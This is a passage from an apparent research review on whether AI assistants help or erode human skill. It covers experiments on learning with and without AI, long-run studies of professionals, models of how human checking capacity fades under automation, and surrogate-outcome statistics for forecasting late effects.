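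In a study by Wiles and colleagues, consultants with GPT-4 scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on a prediction task. Everyone then answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and the researchers found no evidence that the GPT-4 group did better. They compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which lets people lift more only while they wear it. The study had 573 consultants according to its abstract, of whom 487 seem to have submitted work.

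The consultants' new abilities therefore depended on continued access. Unlike in the fraction trials, there is no sign that the consultants with GPT-4 ended up knowing less than those without it. A firm that can rely on the tool might consider this a good result. But the consultants who had used GPT-4 were worse than the others at predicting which problems it could solve, so they may also have been worse at deciding when to check its answers. Shen and Tamkin mention a study of everyday writing, such as emails and performance reviews, which also found that people did better with AI but not on later tasks without it.

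Three other experiments found that using AI either improved people's understanding of the work they had just done or did not harm it. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues tested 673 IT apprentices in their final year at 12 German vocational schools. ChatGPT raised the apprentices' scores by 26 to 44 percentage points on three tasks, two of which were designed to go beyond their training. After each task, the apprentices answered four questions about it without AI. Those who had used ChatGPT did no worse on any of the tasks, and did better on several.

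The apprentices without ChatGPT had no internet access either, because they take their official exams without it. They had nowhere to look up an unfamiliar idea, so the gain may come from having any source of information at all. Brosch and colleagues also found that apprentices with AI were more likely to attempt the hardest tasks, and someone who never attempts a task can't learn much from it.

In the trial that narrowed the gap between people with more and less education, Cruces and colleagues gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to diagnose from several sources of information. Straight afterwards, participants had to explain the root cause of the problem and recall details without AI. Among less educated participants, AI had raised scores on the original task by 1.24 SD, and those who had used it still scored 0.17 SD higher on the follow-up questions, about one seventh of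 the original gain. More educated participants who had used AI also scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance. The questions were about the case participants had just worked on, so they don't show whether anyone would be better at diagnosing a different problem, and the researchers don't present them as a general test of skill.

The trial with law students has a similar limit. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), by Daniel Schwarcz and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota, describes the trial. About 100 students each wrote a memo combining five sources on an unfamiliar legal rule. Some used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the rest did not. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, AI improved these memos by 50% to 70%. Everyone then applied the rule to a client's case without AI, and the students who had used AI earlier did better.

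But Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* explains that the students could consult the memo they had written earlier. Those who had used AI therefore had better notes, which could account for their advantage even if they had learned nothing extra. A short closed-book quiz between the two memos is better evidence of learning. The AI users did no worse on it, though Schwarcz and his colleagues had expected them to.

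### Who does the thinking

Differences between the tests explain some of the disagreement among these experiments, but many researchers think that how people use the assistant matters more. Shen and Tamkin watched the programmers' screen recordings and sorted 24 of those with AI into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | People | What they did | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 4 | had AI write all the code | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
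| Growing reliance | 4 | began with a question or two, then had AI write the code | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeated debugging | 4 | kept asking AI to fix or check their code | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Code, then questions | 2 | had AI write the code, then asked about it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Code with explanations | 3 | asked for code and an explanation together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Questions about ideas | 7 | asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 minutes | 65% |

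Programmers who used AI to understand the code averaged about 69% on the quiz, slightly above the 67% for programmers without AI. Those who left the work to AI averaged about 33%. Typing out AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference, which suggests that the scores depended on thinking about the code rather than on time spent typing.

The fraction trials show a similar contrast. In Liu and colleagues' repeat trial, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems on their own, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for people who had never had AI.

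At Middlebury, 9% of the students who used AI had it do the work for them, for example by drafting the essay. Their essays were 1.50 SD better than those of students without AI, but they were slightly behind when they wrote alone a week later. Students who used AI mainly to explain things were still 0.24 SD ahead on the later knowledge test. The drafting group probably had only six or seven people, so these figures are very imprecise.

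These comparisons are weaker evidence than those between people with and without AI, because the participants chose how to use the assistant, and keener learners may be the ones who ask for explanations. Suppose that without AI the keener half of a group would score 84% on a quiz and the other half 50%, for an average of 67%. Suppose also that using AI lowers everyone's score by 17 points, however they use it. The keener half ask for explanations and score 67%, while the others ask for finished code and score 33%. The keener half lost as much as everyone else, but asking for explanations would appear to have protected them because their score matches the average without AI.

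Shen and Tamkin's programmers had scores much like those in the example. The similarity doesn't prove that the same thing happened, but the data cannot rule it out. Each pattern also had only two to seven people, so one or two strong programmers could change its average a great deal.

The fraction data contain a direct sign that people sorted themselves in this way. Among the people who could use AI, 12% said they had not used it, and the chat records mostly confirm this. These people solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the people who never had AI. Both groups had practised without help, so the assistant probably didn't cause the difference. More likely, people who were good at fractions or wanted to do them alone chose not to use it. The test beforehand had shown no significant difference between the groups, but it had only three easy problems.

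To avoid this problem, researchers can randomly assign how the assistant works or what instructions people get. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did this. In four of them, learners steered towards doing more of the thinking scored higher on later tests.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Effect on later scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | hints instead of solutions | +0.18 SD |
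| Gallegos | written advice on using AI | +0.22 SD |
| Hou and colleagues | a structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 SD |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | learners had to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 SD |
| Bassner and colleagues | a tutor that guided learners in steps | no clear difference |
| Franco and colleagues | written advice on using AI | no gain in exam scores |

This is the best evidence that the way people use AI affects what they learn, though the effect was modest in three of the four successful experiments. Changing how people use AI may not be enough to improve learning. In the experiment by Franco and colleagues, advice led learners to paste fewer questions into the AI, but their exam scores did not rise.

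Even these experiments don't isolate the effect of who did the thinking. The hint-giving tutor in Turkey differed from the ordinary one by withholding solutions and using material from teachers, and either difference could have helped. Taking notes may help people learn whether or not they use AI. As Fan notes, a student can also read hints passively or check a finished solution carefully.

An assistant can also withhold too much help. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues with 329 students. Some received AI feedback that told them what to change, and others got only questions to prompt reflection. The odds that a student revised their work were about three times as high with direct feedback, and a mixture of both worked best. Beginners often did not know how to act on the questions. The trial measured revisions, not later skill, but it suggests that some learners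 need more than questions.

An assistant can also leave the whole task to the learner and comment afterwards. In another trial that Fan describes, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while AI assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, one of the largest gains in this research.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. For 20 minutes, two groups could ask a simulated AI for help, and each request showed them the correct place of one object. Participants earned a point for each solved puzzle. To change how much help people asked for, the researchers made one group lose 0.1 points per request and the other 0.18. A third group had no help. Everyone then solved more puzzles alone.

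People asked for help an average of 6.7 times when it was cheap and 3.3 times when it was expensive, though this difference could be due to chance. In the final puzzles, all three groups were equally accurate, but those who had been offered cheap help were slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 87 for the group with expensive help and 92 for the group with none. Because the price was assigned at random, differences in motivation are unlikely to explain the difference in speed. Offering help did no visible harm when it was expensive enough that people used it sparingly.

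Wu and colleagues also measured what share of their time on a puzzle people spent working before they asked for help. Those who worked alone for longer improved more. After accounting for this and initial ability, the researchers found no clear link between how many times people asked and how much they improved. This supports the idea that people's own thinking matters more than the amount of help they get, but participants chose when to ask, so the evidence has the same weakness as the findings on the six patterns of use.

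### Lost skill or lost motivation

People may perform worse just after losing the assistant because they are annoyed, or unwilling to do what it was doing for them a minute ago, rather than because they have become less able. The difference matters because motivation may return after a break or with a good enough reason to try, whereas a lost skill needs practice.

This objection applies most clearly to the fraction and reading trials. Liu and colleagues told participants that their pay did not depend on how many problems they solved, took the assistant away without warning, and tested them immediately. They treat skipping a problem as a sign of low motivation, independent of ability, but people also skip problems they can't solve.

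We estimate that skipping alone accounts for a little over a third of the gap between the groups in the original fraction trial, and about the same share in the repeat trial. In the original trial, people who had used AI skipped 20% of the problems and solved 57%, so they solved 71% of those they attempted. If they had skipped only 11%, like the other group, and kept the same success rate, they would have solved about 63% of all the problems, which would close 6 points of the 17-point gap. The rest of the gap comes from wrong answers, which could reflect weaker skill or careless answering by people who had lost interest.

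Liu and colleagues suggest that motivation partly explains their results. If AI solves a problem in seconds, people may come to expect that speed, so working alone then feels harder than before. That would be a drawback of using AI even if nobody had forgotten how to do fractions. The researchers did not test anyone again later, so the effect could have worn off within the hour.

If motivation on the test explains the losses, they should be smaller when people earn something for right answers. Five of the experiments differ in whether they offered such a reward.

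| Study | Paid for right answers? | Time before the test | Result without AI, compared with people who never had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | no | none | solved fewer problems |
| Shen and Tamkin | no | none | lower quiz scores |
| Wu and colleagues | yes | a short break | equally accurate, but slower after cheap help |
| Cruces and colleagues | yes | none | slightly better among the less educated |
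| Contractor and Reyes | yes, in lottery tickets | none, then a week | better both times |

Scores fell only in the two studies where right answers earned nothing. This fits the objection, but the studies also differ in their tasks, their participants and how easily people could get a complete answer from the AI. None of the studies varied the payment at random, so we can't tell which difference was responsible.

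Motivation could also have mattered earlier, while people were still learning. Shen and Tamkin paid every programmer a flat $150 and told them to finish as fast as they could, so the programmers had little reason to learn Trio for its own sake. Afterwards, some of the AI users said they had been "lazy" and wished they had been more attentive. They had missed a chance to gain a skill rather than lost one, since none of them had known Trio before. Many employees also have deadlines and no quiz to prepare for, so they may make the same choice.

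Reluctance to try without AI does not explain all the results. The people who solved logic puzzles earned money for each one, so working slowly reduced their earnings, yet those who had been offered cheap help were still slower. The Brazilian students took their test more than six weeks after preparing their presentations, when any irritation at losing ChatGPT should have passed. In their case, the shorter study time is a more likely explanation for at least part of the gap.

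## What happens to professional skill over months of use?

Most experiments that take an AI assistant away do so after an hour or less, which is too short to show how professional skill changes over months. Few studies follow professionals for that long, and their results conflict. Senior patent lawyers judged documents better after three months with AI, and customer support agents kept some of their extra speed when the tool failed. But doctors working without AI found fewer bowel growths after their clinics introduced it than they had before.

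### Patent lawyers after three months

The claims in a patent application define what the patent protects. Lawyers usually need years of supervised practice to write good claims, because one careless word can narrow the protection. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps or hinders that learning in a randomised trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms.

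The lawyers in each firm who got access to InFlow, a Google writing tool, were chosen at random. InFlow could rewrite passages, insert new text, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies. The 90 lawyers with access also received training in using it for patents. The other 43 kept their usual legal software and got InFlow after the trial.

*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the paper, describes the tests. After about 10 days and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent from an inventor's notes and drawings, and those in the AI group could use InFlow. At 90 days, everyone also took a test without AI in redlining, which means marking corrections directly on a document. The lawyers corrected a fictional patent draft full of errors in substance and style, and wrote five to ten comments on its strengths and weaknesses.

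The test imitates how patent lawyers review one another's work. Among other things, they look for "patent profanity", words such as "must" and "essential" that can needlessly limit a claim.

Six lawyers from a separate firm graded the work. Two of them scored each piece for legal enforceability, accuracy, useful breadth, completeness and clarity, without knowing who had used AI. The two graders' scores correlated at only 0.47 to 0.59, so they disagreed a good deal about the same document.

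| Test | Who could use AI | Lawyers who finished (no AI group / AI group) | AI group compared with the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, day 10 | AI group | 35 / 70 | +0.34 SD |
| Drafting, day 90 | AI group | 31 / 67 | +0.38 SD |
| Redlining, day 90 | nobody | 29 / 62 | seniors +0.45 SD, juniors no average gain |

Juniors, meaning lawyers with less than seven years' experience, gained more than seniors on the drafts they wrote with AI. In the redlining test, seniors who had used AI did better than seniors who had not, while juniors showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that juniors who had used AI had more strong scores and more low ones than juniors who had not. A partner who saw only the drafts would miss these results and conclude that the tool had helped juniors most.

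Autor told Fortune that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' tackles Gen Z's AI paradox*). He thought only lawyers who already understood the work well enough could use the tool to get better at it. This fits research on desirable difficulties, in which a challenge helps learners only if they have enough background to meet it.

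But the trial is too small to establish that juniors and seniors learn differently. Only 24 juniors took the redlining test, and seven of them had worked without AI. Based on the group sizes, the margin of error for juniors is roughly 0.8 to 0.9 SD either way, so they could have gained as much as the seniors or lost as much. The margin for seniors is about half an SD, so their gain is uncertain too. The wider spread among juniors is also weak evidence, because seven people give a very poor estimate of how much scores normally vary.

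The seniors may also have done better because they had learned where AI's writing tends to go wrong, rather than because they had better legal judgment. They had spent three months correcting it, and the researchers used AI to generate the faulty draft. That skill is useful in a firm that uses AI, but it might not help with a colleague's draft. Redlining is also closer to a senior lawyer's ordinary work than to a junior's, so juniors may have learned things about drafting that the test did not pick up.

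Poor motivation is a less likely explanation here than in the short experiments with fractions, since the lawyers earned an hourly rate for taking the tests. Dropout does not seem to explain the results either, because about two thirds of each group finished the redlining test, although those who left may have differed in ways the totals do not show.

### The registration and Google's role

The researchers registered their plan for the trial in May 2025, three days after the listed start and long before the last tests. The public entry, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), lists the quality of the lawyers' work, as judged by independent graders, as a main outcome and includes the same five grading criteria.

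Two differences between the plan and the finished trial affect the evidence on skill. The plan allowed for up to 350 participants, and it included redlining tests both at the start and three months later. In the trial, lawyers took the redlining test only at the end, so the seniors' 0.45 SD is a difference between two groups at day 90, not a measured improvement in the same people. An earlier test would have made the comparison more precise, which matters with so few juniors. The entry also doesn't include the seven-year dividing line between juniors and seniors. According to Park, the researchers adopted it as an industry convention on the advice of Google's lawyers.

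Google made the tool, conducted the study and paid its direct costs. Lichtenberg reports that all six of Autor's co-authors worked for Google, and that Autor, an economist at MIT, was a visiting fellow at Google. The law firms also did patent work for the company. The registration lists Google's goals for acquiring users as a reason for making the AI group twice as large as the other.

Google therefore stood to benefit from a good result. The outside graders did not know who had used AI, which protects the scores from that interest, and the company published the unflattering finding about juniors. Even so, a repeat of the study by researchers with no connection to the tool would be more useful than further analysis of the same 91 people.

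### Customer support during outages

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer support agents at a software company, found signs of lasting learning. An AI tool read each customer's messages and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could use a difference-in-differences design.

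With the tool, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained the most. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* reports a 34% gain for that group, a figure from an earlier version of the study.

The tool sometimes broke down, which gave the researchers a natural test of what agents had learned. During an outage, agents who had used AI for weeks had to answer customers without suggestions. Technical faults caused the outages, so there was little reason to expect customers' problems to be unusually easy or hard during them. If the tool had only been supplying answers, agents should have gone back to their old speed as soon as it stopped.

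Customer support agents who had worked with an AI tool handled chats faster when the tool was down than they had before it was introduced, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. Agents also get faster with experience, so the comparison has to account for the speed they would have gained without the tool.

Several features of the job may have helped the agents learn. The tool's developers had trained it on the company's past chats, giving particular weight to those of its best agents, so its suggestions showed beginners roughly how an expert would reply. Customers often had the same problems, and an agent who saw a good reply to a billing question many times a week would almost certainly remember some of it. Customers' answers also showed within minutes whether a suggestion had worked.

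Patent lawyers rarely get such feedback, because years can pass before anyone challenges a claim in court. The outages also tested agents' speed on familiar problems soon after they had last used the tool, so the results do not show how much agents would remember after a month without it, or whether they could spot a bad suggestion.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Scientific American reports that in a survey of American health workers, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared they would lose skills by relying too much on AI. The survey doesn't show whether any of them have lost skills.

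During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to Gan and Gan (2026) in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*.

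A plausible explanation is that doctors had come to rely on the AI to direct their attention and searched less well without it. But the detection rate also depends on how many patients have adenomas. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 80% of the patients who have them. If 35.5% of patients have adenomas, the detection rate is 28.4%. If only 28% of later patients have them, the rate falls to 22.4%, with no change in the doctors' skill.

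The mix of patients could have changed if doctors used AI for higher-risk patients and did procedures on lower-risk patients without it. Doctors might also have been busier in the later period, or their centres might have changed staff or equipment. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule these out unless the researchers measure and adjust for them, or compare the results with those of similar centres without AI. Gan and Gan accept the fall as evidence of weaker unaided performance but say the design cannot separate lost skill from less effort or a different mix of patients.

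The contrast with the senior patent lawyers may be partly real, because the lawyers still had to read and revise what AI wrote, whereas a tool that marks growths on a screen does part of the searching. But the two studies also differ in design, and only the one that found the lawyers' gain was randomised.

### Pupils who used AI for homework

The largest long-run study, by Strömberg and colleagues, followed 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12, some of whom began using AI for homework. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* that homework scores rose by 18% and time spent on homework fell by 30%. Within six months, the pupils' monthly exam scores had fallen by 20%. Scores on college entrance exams were 18% to 24% lower, and the damage was greatest after two years.

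If these are percentages of the mark itself, a pupil who would have scored 70 scored 56. That is a very large loss from a change in how someone does homework, so the direction is more believable than the exact size. Pupils also chose whether to use AI. Those who were losing interest in school may have been quicker to let it do their homework, and their marks might have fallen anyway. The losses among the fastest finishers, mentioned earlier, suggest that those pupils had the AI do their homework.

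This result may not apply to workers. Pupils do homework to learn, so saving time on it has no value if they learn nothing. A lawyer's draft is useful to a client even if the lawyer learned nothing by writing it. Most workers also already have the skill and keep using parts of it, while the pupils were learning new material every week that built on earlier topics. Trainees are most like the pupils, because firms give them routine tasks partly so that they will learn.

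In this study, early homework scores moved in the opposite direction from later exam scores, and the gap was still growing long after most experiments with AI would have ended.

### Does unassisted skill matter if the tool is always there?

One objection to all of these tests is that few people will have to work without AI. Employers do not judge accountants by their long division, because accountants always have calculators. If a lawyer will always have a drafting assistant, a firm could reasonably care only about the quality of the assisted draft. The objection is convincing for skills whose only purpose is to produce something that the tool produces reliably.

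An AI assistant's constant availability is a weaker reason to let a skill fade when people need that skill to check the assistant's work, because the assistant can be wrong. The person who signs the work usually remains responsible for it. For example, Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, notes that the US patent office's guidance on AI requires patent lawyers to check the accuracy of what they submit.

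Lijo's formula for how long to check a draft can help estimate the effect of fading skill. In the earlier example, a worker took an average of 5 minutes to find an error when there was one, checked each draft for about 12 minutes, and let errors through in 0.85% of drafts. Suppose the worker loses practice and that average rises to 10 minutes. Even if the same AI is always available and still errs in 10% of drafts, the worker should now check each draft for about 18 minutes, and errors get through in 1.7% of drafts, twice as many as before.

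Workers may not notice the effect on their skills, because each decision to rely on the tool can be sensible. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) points out that accepting advice is rational when it is usually right, but doing so removes the practice that builds expertise. The paper also describes an experiment in which people could decline to judge when unsure. They declined 35% of the time without AI and 1% of the time when AI advice appeared automatically. The experimenters chose questions on which the advice was almost always wrong, so the result may not carry over to a reliable assistant.

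### How a better checker can leave people less able to check

Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of this problem. They consider an organisation in which people and an automated checker together look for errors, such as faults in a software update. Verification capacity is people's ability to find a particular kind of error without the checker. It changes according to a simple rule:

K next period = q × K now + new practice and training

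Here K is the skill that people have gained through training and practice, and q is the share of it that remains from one period to the next. If q is 0.9 and nobody practises, 10% of the skill disappears each period. Practice costs money because people doing a task by hand are slower than the machine, so the organisation has to decide how much practice to pay for.

The model measures how well people and the checker can tell faulty work from sound work using a quantity called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It is the distance, in standard deviations, between how suspicious faulty work looks and how suspicious sound work looks. In Gan and Gan's example,

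d′² = 0.25 + K + G

where 0.25 is what someone without special training can contribute and G is what the checker contributes. G is zero when the checker is down. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound work, the share of errors that they catch is

Φ(d′ − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x.

People's skill seems to matter less with a better checker, as long as the checker is working. Suppose an organisation has a skill level of 0.48 and is considering paying to raise it to 1.48. With a weak checker (G = 2.25), the extra skill would raise detection from 53% to 64%. With a strong one (G = 16), it would raise detection only from 99.3% to 99.5%, so the organisation has little reason to pay. But if the strong checker fails, the same extra skill would raise detection from about 21% to 37%.

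Gan and Gan calculated what an organisation would do to minimise its total costs, including the full cost of errors. The table shows the result after the checker has worked for a long time without interruption.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
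| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In this example, the organisation knows that skill will fade and lets it happen because practice costs more than it saves. If it bears only part of the harm from its errors, it keeps even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm catches only 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

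The model also supports part of the objection. Over a long period that includes failures, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. If only the average matters, the strongest checker is worth the loss of skill. The case for it is weaker if errors during a failure are especially harmful, because the organisation with the strongest checker misses 41.3% of errors during a failure, compared with 23.0% for the one with the weakest.

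These percentages come from values that Gan and Gan chose, not from measurements of a real organisation. The model also assumes that people know when the checker has failed. If it begins to miss errors without anyone noticing, for example because the work has changed, people may keep trusting it and have no reason to start retraining. Some tools also make human expertise more valuable instead of replacing it. The senior patent lawyers may have had such a tool, since they became better at finding faults while using it.

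Gan and Gan cite research showing that people lose skills they don't use, and lose mental skills and skills requiring accuracy faster than physical ones. Airline pilots who rely on automation retain their ability to handle the controls better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. No study of AI-assisted work has yet measured the whole sequence, from less practice to worse checking to the time that retraining takes.

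### Keeping enough skill to check

Retraining people after a tool fails may be too late. Suppose checking requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to help. A team that starts at 1 falls to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.73 before the training takes effect. To stay at or above 1 until then, it has to start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37. An organisation can manage with less if it can postpone decisions, bring in outside experts, or accept more false alarms while the checker is down.

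Some jobs require regular practice by law. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, or else complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. An airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days. These rules set a minimum amount of practice, and Gan and Gan argue that organisations should also test whether people can still find errors without the AI tool.

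A firm could do this by planting known errors in documents and asking staff to find them unaided, much as the redlining test did. It would need many documents to notice a gradual decline. In Gan and Gan's example, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases can distinguish a team that catches half of all errors from one that catches 90%, but it cannot reliably detect a single period's loss of skill.

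## When can an early measurement stand in for a late one?

It can take months to find out whether an AI assistant has weakened people's skills or left errors in their work, but a firm usually has to decide sooner whether to keep the tool. Medical researchers have the same problem. A cancer trial that counts deaths may take many years, so researchers sometimes measure whether tumours shrink instead. Statisticians have worked out when such a surrogate outcome can safely replace the late one.

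A treatment can improve an early measure that predicts the late outcome well and still make the late outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, a type of abnormal heart rhythm. People with these arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drug was approved because it reduced the arrhythmias. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

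### Prentice's condition

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure counts as a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the late outcome. For this to work, the early measure has to capture the whole link between the two. If W is the treatment, S the early measure and Y the late outcome, the condition is

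P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

For an early measurement to stand in for a late one, once we know a person's early result, also knowing which treatment they had must not improve our prediction of their late result. The early measurement must also help predict the late one.

An early measurement can stand in for a late one only if the treatment affects the late outcome entirely through the early one. Tumour shrinkage can't stand in for survival if a drug has side effects that kill patients regardless of whether their tumours shrink.

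*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the condition can fail even when a treatment affects the late result only through the early one, if something unmeasured influences both results. Suppose keen workers do well both in training exercises and in their later work, and a tool raises everyone's exercise scores. A less keen worker with the tool may then get the same score as a keen worker without it. Among people with the same score, those with the tool will do worse later, even if the tool did them no harm.

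A surrogate is also valid only for the treatments under comparison. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood-pressure drugs but probably not in a trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Similarly, the number of tests that code passes might be a fair way to compare two coding agents but not to compare an agent with a programmer.

Prentice's definition concerns whether a treatment has an effect, not the effect's size or direction. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out a treatment that improves early scores but worsens late outcomes. People with higher early scores must tend to have better late outcomes, the treatment must not lower early scores, and treated people must do at least as well later as untreated people with the same early score.

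### The surrogate index

A single early measure rarely captures everything that matters, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into one prediction. Their method needs two sets of data. The first is past records that contain early measures S, background traits X (such as age or education) and the late outcome Y. Researchers use these records to estimate

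μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

which is the average late outcome among people with given early measures and traits. This prediction is the surrogate index. The second set of data comes from a new experiment that has early measures but no late outcome yet. The researchers calculate the index for each participant, and the estimated long-run effect is

τ = average μ(S, X) in the treated group − average μ(S, X) in the control group

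Suppose that in past records each extra point in mathematics is associated with $100 more in later yearly earnings, and each extra point in reading with $50 more. If a new teaching programme raises mathematics scores by 2 points and reading scores by 4, its estimated effect on later earnings is 2 × $100 + 4 × $50 = $400 a year.

The method relies on three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that the treated and control groups do not differ in unmeasured ways that affect the results. Random assignment ensures this. Surrogacy is Prentice's condition, applied to people with the same traits. Comparability means that people with the same early measures and traits have the same average late outcome in the past records as in the new experiment. Researchers cannot check surrogacy or comparability with these two datasets, because nobody in the experiment has a late outcome yet.

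Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme whose long-run results were already available. A randomised trial of 5,445 welfare recipients in Riverside had found that the programme raised the average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set the long-run results aside, fitted an index on 13,725 people from three other places, and tried to predict the nine-year effect in Riverside.

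| Early results used | Effect on employment so far | Long-run effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| First 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| First 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| First 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

Anyone who assumed after 18 months that the early effect would last would have overestimated the long-run effect by more than 80%, while the index estimate was close. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports another successful test, in which index estimates after the first month were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months.

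But the Riverside prediction depends heavily on the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same 18 months of data would fit anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4 points. The researchers could tell that 18 months was long enough, and three months too short, only because they had the nine-year results for comparison.

### Why an index would misjudge AI tutoring

Bastani and colleagues found that, in the Turkish trial of AI tutors, pupils with an ordinary chatbot did much better than other pupils in practice but worse on the exam. Suppose a school had tried to forecast the exam results with an index fitted on pupils from earlier years, who had practised without AI. Among those earlier pupils, good practice scores would have predicted good exam scores, so the index would have wrongly forecast that the chatbot group would do better on the exam.

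To see the size of the mistake, suppose that pupils without AI average 30 points in practice and 50 in the exam, and that each extra practice point goes with half an extra exam point. The index is then

predicted exam score = 35 + 0.5 × practice score

The averages and the formula are invented, but the percentage differences between the groups in the table come from the trial.

| Group | Practice score | Predicted exam score | Actual exam score |
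|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 44.4 | 57.2 | 41.5 |
| Tutor that gave hints | 68.1 | 69.1 | no detectable difference from 50 |

The index predicts that the ordinary chatbot will raise exam scores by 7.2 points, but they fall by 8.5. Any index that gives practice scores a positive weight would also wrongly predict a rise.

Random assignment ensured unconfoundedness, but surrogacy failed. In this example, pupils who score 44.4 in practice without AI average 57.2 in the exam, while those with the same practice score using the chatbot average 41.5. The chatbot therefore affected exam results in a way that practice scores do not reflect, probably by doing some of the thinking that pupils needed to do themselves.

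Comparability also failed. In the school's old records, a practice score measured the pupil's own work, but in the experiment it sometimes measured the chatbot's. Records from classes with the same mix of pupils with and without the chatbot would have solved this problem, but surrogacy would still have failed because the same practice score would correspond to different exam results in the two groups.

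Pupils with hints did better than pupils with the ordinary chatbot in both practice and the exam, so practice scores would have ranked the two AI tutors correctly. This fits Prentice's point that a surrogate may work for some comparisons and not others, although with only two tutors the matching order could be luck.

Using several early measures together can predict a late outcome better than using one alone. Athey and colleagues note that clicks on an advertisement may predict purchases when adverts are informative, but not when they are clickbait. Researchers who combine clicks with time spent on the seller's website are less likely to mistake curiosity for interest in buying. A school could likewise record how often pupils ask the AI for the answer, or end each practice session with a few questions to do without AI. The unaided questions are probably the better choice, because they are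 an early version of the exam.

### How often early results reverse

Reversals seem to be rare in online services, which run thousands of experiments a year. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report that most of the 26 experts at a workshop, who came from 15 online platforms and four universities, thought early and late effects usually have the same sign. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that a company may do better with short tests, even if they are less reliable, because it can run more of them.

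The experts also described exceptions, often involving the quality of what people see. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed without some of its quality rules, including one against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook sent people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first and more after a year.

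AI assistance may be closer to these exceptions than to the typical Netflix experiment. Platforms usually compare early and late measurements of the same thing, such as activity in the first week and activity six months later. Sigerson and colleagues report that this simple approach is often hard to beat. Time saved on a report measures something different from the author's skill or the report's hidden errors, so the platforms' good record gives us little evidence that it can predict either one.

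### Common early measures of AI-assisted work

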